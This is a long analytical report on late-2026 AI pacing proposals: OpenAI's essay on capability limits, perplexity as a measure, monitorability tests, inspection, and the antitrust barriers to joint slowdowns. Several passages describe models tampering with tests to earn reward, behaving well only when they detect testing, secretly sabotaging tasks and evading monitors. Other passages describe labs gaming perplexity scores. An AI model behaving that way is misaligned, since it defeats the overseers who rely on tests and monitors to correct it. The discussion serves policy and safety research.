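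Altman's requests to governments were more detailed than the headings of the company paper. Stanciuc reported that Altman wanted common standards for testing capabilities, assessing risks and keeping human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. He also asked for rapid incident reporting and for secure channels between governments, technical experts and infrastructure operators. A power company, for example, could then learn of a new kind of attack by AI agents before the agents reached its network.

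Altman added that the standards shouldn't lock in the companies already ahead, and that they should support developers of both open and closed models. This fits his second danger, since rules that only three companies could afford to follow might concentrate power even if they reduced accidents. But open models make the first danger harder to manage, because once a developer publishes a model for download, it can't withdraw the model if the safeguards fail.

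Altman told the Council that a race doesn't excuse reckless choices. He said that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and promised that it would do so again. This sounds more confident than his remark at DealBook eight weeks later, when he presented pressure and rivals as the reasons human control is hard to ensure. A lab can refuse to be rash for a while even if each refusal puts it at some disadvantage. Still, his promise to the Council is less reliable if OpenAI can't always slow down alone, and if it can, it has less need of an agreement.

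Altman and Amodei both called for global cooperation at the UN. OpenAI had just asked the United States to lead a global approach. But President Trump came out against one, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

Altman also raised the subject inside OpenAI, taking employees through three proposals that the industry had been discussing, according to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*. The newsletter predicted that OpenAI would discover how difficult it is to pace AI, let alone to get every frontier developer to agree on how to do it.

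### The essay of 30 November

Altman and Brockman published their fullest proposal on Monday 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which both men and the company signed. At DealBook, Altman had said that he and Brockman differ over the risks and over what would prevent a loss of control. The essay states a position both could endorse, which may be one reason it is short and general.

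They believe AI should "maximize human empowerment" and leave people in control of the future. For that reason, they want AI development to continue, but within a limit on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They write that AI already speeds up scientific discovery, helps find treatments for diseases and strengthens defences against cyberattacks, and they think it imperative to keep building smarter systems.

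Altman and Brockman then look at AI development from three overlapping perspectives, which they call commercial, national and human. Commercially, they think competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent concentration of power. Nationally, countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems, which they see as vital to their security.

A company that looks only at its market wants a better model than its rivals have, and a government that looks only at its security wants a better one than its enemies have, so neither has much reason to stop. The reason for a limit has to come from the human perspective. From that perspective, everyone loses if AI ends up making society's decisions, including the winning country's citizens and the winning company's shareholders. Altman and Brockman write that society must preserve individual agency, freedom and humanity's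 control over its own future. They would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up this control. "This is a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make," they add, as Constantin reported.

#### Limits relative to people

Their first principle is that superintelligence should be subject to evolving limits on how smart it becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as human capabilities grow and as people become more confident in safety, security and alignment techniques.

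Altman and Brockman argue that even if developers built a perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). That would be a reason to limit even an AI that does what people intend. Imagine a finance ministry with an AI adviser whose goals match the public's and whose advice is always right. If no official can follow its reasoning, they can only accept or reject its advice without understanding it. After a few rejections turned out badly, they would probably accept everything. The adviser would then be making the decisions, and nobody could tell if it stopped being right.

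This extends the case for limits beyond accidents. In the 2013 race model, a lab that took every precaution ran no risk of disaster, but Altman and Brockman think a lab could succeed at all its alignment work and still help transfer control to AI. Their view is close to the worry about gradual disempowerment, though their remedy applies to what labs build and wouldn't stop firms and ministries from handing decisions to the AI they already have.

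A simple way to picture the principle is to write A for the capability of the best AI, H for the capability of people and L for the largest gap that society considers safe. The rule is then

A − H ≤ L.

AI may advance if L grows, because people have found better ways to supervise systems smarter than themselves, or if H grows, because people have become more capable. This is only an illustration, since no one has a single scale for measuring both people and AI.

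The second route requires a careful definition of H, because people who use AI tools can do far more than people without them. If H includes those tools, each better model raises H, which allows an even better model, and the limit might rise almost as fast as the labs' models improve. If H counts only what people can do unaided, it will barely change over a few years, and nearly all the progress would have to come from better supervision. The unaided version seems closer to the purpose of the principle, since a person who depends on AI to check AI hasn't clearly kept control. If an agreement didn't specify which definition applied, labs would be tempted to choose the more generous one.

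#### Safeguards before each threshold

The second principle is that labs should have to show that sufficient safeguards are in place before going beyond each capability threshold. In practice, a lab would measure its model as it became more capable, stop at the threshold, present its evidence and continue only if the evidence was good enough. It would repeat this at the next threshold, presumably with a higher standard of proof.

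The second principle puts the burden of proof on the lab, so a lab that tests poorly would lack the evidence it needs to go ahead. Under many existing arrangements, a company goes ahead unless somebody finds a serious problem, so poor testing can help it by missing problems.

Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress with perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and other evaluations. Pachocki had proposed shared measures of this kind on 22 November. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on monitorability, which is how well people can tell what a model is doing and why. That is a sensible place to start, because most other safeguards depend on monitorability. A lab that can't follow what its model is doing will find it hard to show that the model is honest or would accept being switched off.

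*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) distinguishes the capability score from the safeguard. A score might show that a model has become capable enough to need extra scrutiny, but reviewers would still have to decide whether people can monitor it well enough for the work to continue. Labs could therefore agree on how to measure capability and still disagree about whether a particular model should go ahead.

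#### Why the rules should be shared

In the essay, Altman and Brockman address competition most directly when they argue that labs need shared standards so that the more cautious ones don't fall behind. They cite OpenAI as an example, writing that it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost".

The argument is consistent with the models of competition between labs. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm that slowed down alone lost twice as much profit growth as it did when its rival slowed down too. A shared rule would limit labs to the smaller loss. Caution would still reduce their profit growth, because customers would wait longer for better models, but it would no longer give a lab's rivals a lead.

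The argument about cautious labs is also convenient for a company, because the company can blame any failure to slow down on others for not agreeing. A lab that believed its next model might escape human control should hold it back with or without an agreement. Altman and Brockman seem to accept this, because their commitment never to build superintelligence if doing so means losing human control has no exception for what rivals do. They use the argument to explain why others should join an agreement, and it would be a poor excuse for OpenAI if others refused.

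### What Altman and Brockman left open

Constantin noted that the essay doesn't settle where the first limit should be set, who would check that labs obey it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. Faisal added that the essay has no timetable.

Which labs have to stop depends on where the first limit is set. If it is just above OpenAI's best model and just below Anthropic's, Anthropic must pause and prove its safeguards while OpenAI catches up. If it is far above both, neither has to change anything for now. Labs can easily agree on the principle because it doesn't yet favour anyone, but their interests will start to conflict when somebody proposes a specific limit.

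Who does the checking matters just as much. A lab that judged its own monitorability could gain or lose billions of dollars depending on the answer. Rival labs would have the expertise, but they would benefit from delaying a competitor, and no lab wants to show them its unreleased models. That leaves governments, independent evaluators or some new body, and each would need access to the models and enough skilled staff to understand them.

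The lack of a penalty is the omission that most weakens the argument about cautious labs. If a lab can break the rule and lose nothing, the labs that keep it are back in a unilateral pause, with the greater losses that the shared rule was supposed to spare them. Because the labs would know this in advance, each would have a reason to expect the others to cheat and to prepare for it. Besides a fine, the penalty could be that the other labs are free to resume at once, or that large customers refuse to buy from the lab that broke the rule. The labs would have to know the penalty before they signed.

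Altman and Brockman had answered some of these questions in 2023, when they and Sutskever proposed an agency that would check compliance and could restrict what a lab deployed. At the UN, Altman wanted countries to verify compliance. According to Faisal, he and Brockman did not mention government involvement in their November essay, although *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) had set out principles for legislation hours earlier. They did write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. It is hard to see how a society could decide that, or make a reluctant company comply, without its government.

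They may simply have wanted a first step that labs could take by themselves. In 2023 they suggested that companies begin voluntarily and countries follow, and the essay would fit the first half of that plan. They may also have thought that a call for government control would put off the Trump administration. The essay doesn't confirm either explanation, and labs shouldn't assume that OpenAI still supports the agency it supported in 2023.

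### Are these limits at all?

Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning and technology, thought the proposal had very little substance. His commentary *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), which has the same title as the essay, quoted both principles and called the essay "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

He has a point, because no lab had to do anything differently after the essay appeared. The limit is also meant to evolve. If the labs themselves decide when confidence in their safety methods has grown enough to change it, they can reach the limit, say their confidence has grown and continue.

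There is still a reasonable case for starting with principles, and OpenAI offered the essay only as a starting point for shared standards. If OpenAI set a number, it would look as if the company had picked it to suit its own models. Doing so would also fit poorly with the view that society should decide how far AI may go. A fixed number could also soon be wrong, because nobody knows how quickly supervision will improve. Labs that accept the second principle would at least be agreeing that they owe somebody proof, and outsiders could hold them to that when the first threshold came near.

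Downes's objection is more or less right if the labs themselves decide when a limit may loosen, but too strong if an independent body decides. A speed limit that rises when engineers improve the road is still a speed limit, as long as the drivers don't decide when the road is good enough. Altman and Brockman haven't said who would decide.

The case for starting with principles also gets weaker with time. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had already put their 2023 ideas under the heading "A starting point". Without waiting for other labs, OpenAI could have proposed a provisional threshold and a specific test of monitorability, applied them to its own next model and invited others to criticise the result. That would have been more useful than a second statement of principle, even if the threshold had turned out to be badly wrong.

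Alek Westover, writing for the AI Futures Project on the same day, raised a different problem. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), he criticised plans that require a company to convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and to halt development if it can't. He was discussing this general approach and not the essay, but the essay's second principle has a lot in common with that approach.

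Westover's first objection is that blocking dangerous deployments comes too late and covers too little. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. Thieves could also steal a lab's research discoveries even if the lab never released a dangerous model. OpenAI's version is less open to the objection about lateness, because capability thresholds could stop a lab several times before it reached the point of danger, and Altman had told the UN that the strong case should come before training. It protects no better against theft unless the safeguards a lab must demonstrate include good security.

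Westover's second objection, which is harder to answer, is that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would therefore have to rely on loose judgments while under great pressure to let progress continue. He expects that they would often approve dangerous models, so the companies would carry on as before with the reviewers' approval.

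If he is right, reviewers who took the second principle seriously would stop every lab at the first dangerous threshold, possibly for years, while reviewers who didn't would make the race look safer than it is. Altman and Brockman make the first threshold somewhat easier to meet by basing it on monitorability, since showing that people can follow what a model is doing requires less than showing that the model is safe. But the later thresholds will presumably require more.

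### What the essay adds to the DealBook remark

At DealBook, Altman left open how to keep people in control and proposed no specific agreement between labs. Twelve days later, the essay proposed that labs agree to limit how far AI gets ahead of people, with proof of safeguards at each step. It also explained, as the DealBook remark had not, why a lab that wants to be careful should want its rivals to accept the same rule.

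The essay's proposal would do much less to limit what other companies may try. It could help labs that share Altman's goal and mainly fear being overtaken, if they can find a checker they all trust. It includes no way to deal with a company that refuses to sign, or that signs and cheats. Lehane's mandatory rules and the agency proposed in 2023 were better suited to such a company, because neither would have needed its consent.

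## Could a text-prediction score show where the limits lie?

An agreement to stop at a certain level of capability is of little use unless labs can tell when they have reached it. On 22 November 2026, four days after DealBook, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested using perplexity scores to measure this. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that labs should use the scores to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Altman called the post "the most important thing OpenAI has published in a while", as Stanciuc reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026). The essay that Altman and Brockman signed eight days later suggested the same measure.

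The proposal came just after a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and a report on AI speeding up AI research. The two had unsettled many people in the industry, as Kahn noted in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (2026).

### How the score works

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Researchers test the model on text it hasn't seen and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Better models give those tokens higher probabilities.

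Take the sentence "She put the kettle on", and treat each word as one token. Suppose a model has read "She" and gives the four words that follow these probabilities:

| Next word | Probability | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| put | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| the | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| kettle | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| on | 0.80 | 0.223 |

Log-perplexity is the average of the last column. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, that is

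log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

The four values add up to 6.215, so their average, the log-perplexity, is about 1.55. Perplexity is the exponential of that, e^1.55, or about 4.7. On average, the model's uncertainty was equal to that of choosing between 4.7 equally likely words. It typically gave the right word a probability of about 21% (1/4.7, the geometric mean of the four probabilities). A model that gave every right word a probability of 100% would have a log-perplexity of 0.

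A program that predicts text well can also compress it, by using short codes for words it expects and longer ones for words it doesn't. Pachocki thinks modern AI gets most of its intelligence from training better compressors on huge amounts of data, and that other techniques mostly harness this intelligence. Understanding a text helps in predicting it. For example, someone who had to guess the last line of a mathematical proof would do much better if they could follow the proof.

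### What OpenAI published

Pachocki gave log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for OpenAI's current models. New results on open mathematics problems started to appear at about 0.76. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70, but wrote that he doesn't know what they will be and that perhaps nobody is testing for them yet.

The probabilities these scores represent depend on the base of the logarithm. Pachocki treats the measure as equivalent to cross-entropy loss, which researchers normally calculate with natural logarithms. On that basis, a score of 0.91 means a typical probability of about 40% for the right token, and 0.68 means about 51%. With base-2 logarithms, the probabilities would be 53% and 62%.

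The difference between 40% and 51% builds up over a long text. Over 100 tokens, a model at 0.68 would give the correct sequence a probability about ten billion times higher than a model at 0.91 would (e^23, because the gap of 0.23 is multiplied by 100). According to Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), the scores are for predicting computer code that OpenAI kept out of training. Code is full of repeated names and closing brackets, so these percentages are probably higher than they would be for a novel.

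Pachocki proposed that developers commit to "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Stanciuc noted that Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be or when it should start.

He also gave four caveats about the measure. Scores are hard to compare across labs, and they don't closely track performance on useful tasks. They don't capture improvements that come after pretraining or from longer reasoning. Nobody knows how low they can go, so a small late improvement in the score may mean a large jump in ability.

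### Comparing one lab with another

Labs divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its score per token. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word text equally well, so that their negative logarithms both add up to 910. If one lab divides the text into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their models score 0.91 and 0.70 respectively. The second model would seem to have reached the range where Pachocki expects transformative capabilities, while the first would seem comparable to GPT-4.

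Labs can fix this by dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens. Defenders of the idea replied that the adjustment wasn't hard and that nobody had made a specific proposal yet. Davidmanheim thought that if OpenAI wanted a common rule, it shouldn't have left its rivals to explain why the rule needed adjusting to be fair.

The labs would also need to use the same text. Anthropic published its own scores on 4 December, but according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), only the shapes of the two curves can be compared, because each lab used its own data and units. A common test would need text that none of the models had seen, and somebody would have to keep replacing it, because published text soon ends up in training data.

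OpenAI's own series may have a similar problem. GPT-4o divides text differently from GPT-4, and OpenAI's scores may not correct for the change, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a blog post that collected reactions to the proposal. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve was an artefact of how the company measured it. One criticism was that recent models train more on code, so a test on code makes them look better than they are.

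Some evidence counts against that last worry. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tested open-weight models, which anyone can download, on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, all written after the models' training data ended. The models' scores on the three correlated strongly. OpenAI's models may behave differently, but this suggests that a common text would rank most models sensibly.

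A shared limit is still possible, but labs would have to agree on a text and a unit before they agreed on a number. Today's published scores can't be used to decide which lab is closer to that limit.

### What a given score means

In its reactions to Pachocki's post, Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which text-prediction scores. So labs can't set a limit by working out the score at which a model could, for example, take over a power company's network.

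Part of the reason is that perplexity is an average. Suppose one token in a 1,000-token proof carries the key idea and the rest are routine. If a better model raises the probability of that token from 1% to 50%, its log-perplexity on the proof falls by only 0.004, even though it now finds the key step half the time instead of once in a hundred attempts.

Small changes are even harder to interpret because nobody knows the floor, the lowest score a model could reach. No model can predict text perfectly, because writers make choices that nobody could foresee. An improvement from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.60, but only about a sixth if it were 0.30.

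Both caveats complicate a limit, and they are good reasons to put successive limits close together and test broadly at each one. They also help explain why a general score might be useful. Labs write tests for the dangers they have thought of, so a model could pass all of them while gaining an ability nobody had considered. A lab that saw a sharp fall in perplexity would at least know that the model had changed, even if it couldn't tell how from the score.

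### Progress that the score misses

Perplexity measures pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Labs then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, to make it better at solving problems, writing code and working as an assistant. A finished model can also do better by reasoning for longer before it answers. Neither improvement changes the pretrained model's perplexity.

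OpenAI's text-prediction scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, according to Don't Worry About the Vase. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. Nearly all the company's other progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining, and scores only started falling steadily again with GPT-5.3. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed most of what OpenAI released over those years.

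In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called Pachocki's post a valuable contribution and loss "an excellent research tool", but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, a later reasoning model, but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

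Ivanov estimated how much progress such a limit would allow. The analysis covered 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Capability was measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. The first rate is 52% of the second, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

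If closed models follow the same pattern, a cap on perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The effect might be smaller, because labs that couldn't improve pretraining would move people and computing power into reinforcement learning. Ivanov was unsure how well the result transfers to the leading labs, and pointed out that halving the pace would still be better than doing nothing.

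According to 凤凰网, Kaplan argued that the move to reinforcement learning carries a greater risk of models departing from what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this kind of training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If an environment awards points for making a test pass, for example, a model may learn to tamper with the test. A cap on pretraining alone might therefore slow AI down while making each new model less trustworthy.

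So this caveat rules out perplexity as the only limit. It doesn't rule out Pachocki's proposal, which always included "other measurements", but the proposal would have to rely heavily on them. Kaplan suggested measuring overall capability after all training is finished, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Faisal's headline had Anthropic saying that OpenAI's speed limit "won't work", which is a stronger claim than Kaplan's. Kaplan asked for more measurements alongside loss and wrote that he was eager to work on shared ones.

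A combined rule could require a lab to stop when its model crossed any one of several thresholds. A threshold of 145 on Anthropic's capability measure would have required OpenAI to stop at o3 but not at GPT-4.5, whatever the models' losses were. Perplexity would still be useful as an early warning, since labs can track it during pretraining, months before they have a finished product. It would also suit Altman's request at the UN for a safety case before training, because labs can often forecast a model's loss from smaller training runs.

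A limit based on perplexity would also capture progress that a limit on computing power alone would miss, because researchers keep finding ways to train better models with the same number of chips. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus made that point in a personal capacity, but doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure. Ajeya Cotra, also at METR, called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits and hoped other companies would publish their scores.

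### Staying under the limit on paper

A lab under pressure from its rivals might want to worsen its model's score without making the model less capable. 凤凰网 reported Kaplan's view that a lab could do this at almost no cost by changing how it trains. Ivanov gave the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. However capable the model is, its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to text containing that letter.

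Developers could also inflate the score in subtler ways. Suppose a model's true score is 0.68. Its developers cut all its probabilities by a tenth and give the spare 10% to a nonsense token that never appears in real text. The score on each correct token rises by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, so the reported score rises to about 0.79. This makes the model seem no more advanced than those OpenAI has already released. But it still ranks the real tokens in the same order, so the lab can remove the nonsense token and use the model as before.

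Anyone who ran that model on the test text would quickly spot the trick, but a change made during training would be much harder to find. Replying to Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman thought a lab could surely raise perplexity easily while barely hurting the capabilities it cares about. Davidmanheim thought perplexity was harder to game than most other plausible measures, but agreed that a lab could easily game it by sabotaging its own results.

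Labs can inflate their scores on ordinary tests without meaning to cheat, for instance by training on similar questions. A lab that wants to stay within a perplexity limit has to make its score worse, which is unlikely to happen by accident while it is trying to build a better model. The measure may therefore work fairly well for honest labs but badly for a dishonest one, unless outsiders can inspect the model.

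A lab could also obey the limit honestly and still keep racing. Stein-Perlman objected that a limit on models doesn't limit research, so a lab that had reached the limit would keep discovering better methods. Once the limit was loosened, the lab could use them all at once and jump well past any level anyone had tested. He would rather cap computing power or, failing that, require a delay before deployment. Davidmanheim went further and thought all training should stop until labs had agreed on rules.

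A computing cap would also slow the research, since researchers need chips for their experiments, but it has the weakness Tenobrus described. Each limit covers gaps the other leaves, and labs could use both. But that would require a more complicated agreement than the single shared score that made Pachocki's idea attractive.

### Monitorability as the first test

Pachocki's example of a milestone for going past the first limit was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for misbehaviour. He expected the main current ways of checking alignment to become less reliable as log-perplexity fell towards 0.70, and models to become more aware of when people are testing or training them. Recent evidence suggests that models are already becoming harder to monitor. If he is right, a limit based on perplexity would stop labs at roughly the point where their current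 tools fail.

This helps explain why OpenAI would start with monitorability instead of asking labs to prove that a model has good intentions. A model that detects it is being tested may behave well only during the test. A monitor that works during ordinary use gives people evidence about how the model behaves outside tests, so a lab that has misjudged a model may still discover its mistake. The milestone also suits competitors fairly well. If one lab invents a better monitor and shares it, every lab gets closer to passing, and the inventor gives away less than it would by sharing a way to make models smarter.

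OpenAI hasn't said what would count as passing. Developing a successor to today's monitors can't be enough, because the successor might be no better. A usable test would need a task, a score and a pass mark.

Testers could have a model secretly sabotage 300 coding tasks, mix these in with thousands of honest ones, and count how many the monitor catches. Even if it caught all 300, they could be only 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of such cases, because a monitor that misses 1% would still catch all 300 about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). They would also have to count false alarms, or a monitor could pass by flagging everything. If a lab runs a million tasks a day and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, people have 10,000 harmless cases to review every day, and they will soon stop looking carefully.

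The test should include some models that are trying to hide what they are doing. Kaplan has suggested that labs track how well models evade monitoring, which would measure almost the same thing from the model's side. OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore agree more on this than on perplexity.

The harder problem is that testers can only plant the kinds of sabotage they have thought of, and a more capable model may find others. A pass would be good evidence about models slightly more capable than the one tested but weak evidence about models far beyond it, so labs would have to repeat the test at every limit. Stein-Perlman, like Westover, doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to go on. A monitoring test wouldn't provide it, because people might notice misbehaviour and still be unable to stop it.

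The pass mark should also depend on what the model is for. Missing 1% of attempted sabotage might be tolerable in a model that builds websites, but it would be far too much in one that helps design its own successor, because a single unnoticed change could affect every model after it.

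## Could rival companies make and keep such an agreement?

Before a lab risked falling behind by stopping at a threshold, it would want proof that its rivals had stopped there too. It would also need to know exactly what they had promised. Leicht (2026) argued in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "pacing" AI development had become a popular idea in Washington and San Francisco by mid-November, but that nobody knew what it meant or how to do it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes it to mean controlling when developers in a given place build AI above a stated level of capability. Outsiders could check such a promise if they could see enough of what happens inside a lab.

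### What outsiders could check

Computing power is probably the easiest thing to check, because training a frontier model occupies many chips for weeks. Suppose a forbidden training run would occupy all of a lab's chips for 60 days, and inspectors can account for 95% of the lab's chip time. A lab that hid the run in the remaining 5% would need 1,200 days (60 ÷ 0.05). But an experiment that would occupy all the chips for half a day would take only ten days to run in secret. Inspectors who count chip time could therefore catch a large training run and still miss the research that makes the next run more effective. They would also have to know about every chip the lab uses, including rented ones.

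Chip time doesn't show what the chips were doing, so inspectors would also need records of each training run. They would have to run capability and safety tests themselves, or at least watch them being run, because a lab that reports its own results can choose the flattering ones.

All this requires people inside the labs. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier lab give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR's, the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators would check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. He called this the key step for verifying any commitment on pace, and Anthropic has since started working with such evaluators.

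Anthropic let researchers from METR, a nonprofit, review internal data and interview staff. The researchers estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic's rivals learned the result without seeing the data behind it. An agreement on pace would need many measurements like this, and labs would open their records much more readily to a nonprofit than to each other.

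Amodei compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Unlike a bank, though, a lab that has invited evaluators in can send them away, and it would be most tempted to do so when they were about to find something embarrassing. Voluntary access is good evidence that a lab is behaving well now, but weaker evidence that it will be in a year, when it may be falling behind its rivals.

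### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If all the bakers in a town agree to bake fewer loaves, customers pay more for bread, and a court will normally condemn the agreement without asking why the bakers made it. Courts judge many other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. AI labs compete partly by offering better models sooner. If they agree to offer them later, subscribers get less for the same monthly fee, even if the labs' motives are good.

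Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini have already sued over an alleged agreement of this kind, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the lawsuit reached a federal court in northern California on Friday 18 September. The plaintiffs allege that the companies coordinated a slowdown largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Hassabis each publicly agreed with it. They also cite a July statement by AI company staff as a sign that the coordination began earlier.

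The plaintiffs object to what they call a "shortcut", in which companies "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They don't object if a company slows down by itself, or if companies ask the government for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, said that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety. Both sides say they want to prevent a loss of human control, but they disagree about whether rivalry between labs makes it more or less likely.

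On the public evidence, the plaintiffs will probably find it hard to prove an agreement. Executives can all praise the same essay without promising each other anything, and the July statement asked for government support. The plaintiffs would have a much stronger case if the labs now agreed to common limits, as Altman and Brockman proposed on 30 November.

#### Do labs need permission first?

Amodei anticipated the problem in his September essay, which described some useful kinds of coordination as "legally challenging" without government support. He wrote that the government would not need to take part in the labs' discussions but would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work.

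They can both be right, because they may have had different kinds of cooperation in mind. Labs that agree not to train a stronger model before March are keeping a product from their customers, while a lab that shares a test for deception or warns its rivals about an escaped agent is not. Altman's answer works well for common measurements and incident reports, which OpenAI had asked for in September, but much less well for a limit on capability.

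The companies have found little sympathy in Washington. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators tried to add such an exemption to the annual defence bill. But Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate under one. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both more regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse".

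The scope of the companies' request is unclear. Amodei publicly asked for a narrow waiver covering conversations, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to carry out a coordinated slowdown. The narrow waiver would let labs discuss a limit without being sued for talking, but it might not protect them once they adopted one.

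#### What antitrust experts think

In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts how the law should treat AI firms that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety reasons. Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption. The most common answer was that existing law can handle such agreements but that guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. One respondent pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another expected Congress to write a poor exemption and wished for more confidence that today's agencies would do better.

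One expert was troubled by the idea of weighing safety against lost competition at all, and thought the Supreme Court might have ruled it out in *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978). A professional body had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The justices rejected the argument because courts judge an agreement by its effect on competition and leave it to Congress to decide whether competition is good. AI labs would be making much the same argument if they defended a joint slowdown by saying that competition is dangerous.

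Several experts suggested that labs ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. To get one, a company describes what it plans to do, and the department says whether it would currently expect to challenge the plan. Such a letter would be useful, but it doesn't bind private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses under American antitrust law. The people who sued in September were subscribers, so a favorable letter wouldn't have stopped them.

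Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the existing rules give labs more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests, with several routes that offer different degrees of protection. One of the Chamber's experts likewise thought that a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety under current law. Labs could probably agree on how to measure their models without much legal risk. A promise to hold back better models is riskier, but it is the part of the OpenAI essay that would do most to address competition.

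A law that ordered every lab to slow down would avoid most of this problem, since a company that obeys a statute isn't conspiring with its rivals. Another of the Chamber's experts also preferred regulation, but argued for it because the major developers had already shown that their own incentives wouldn't keep the public safe.

### Companies and countries that stay out

Labs have signed broad statements on safety more readily than binding limits. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but the agreement has no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United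 States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

The alerts could be valuable even if nobody slows down. But each signatory decides for itself when testing is appropriate, so a lab under pressure could release an untested model without clearly breaking the agreement. Google's absence is also discouraging, because Hassabis, who heads its AI lab, had publicly supported Amodei's slowdown eight weeks earlier. Google may have been wary of signing anything with its competitors while subscribers were suing it over that support, although OpenAI and Anthropic signed despite being defendants too.

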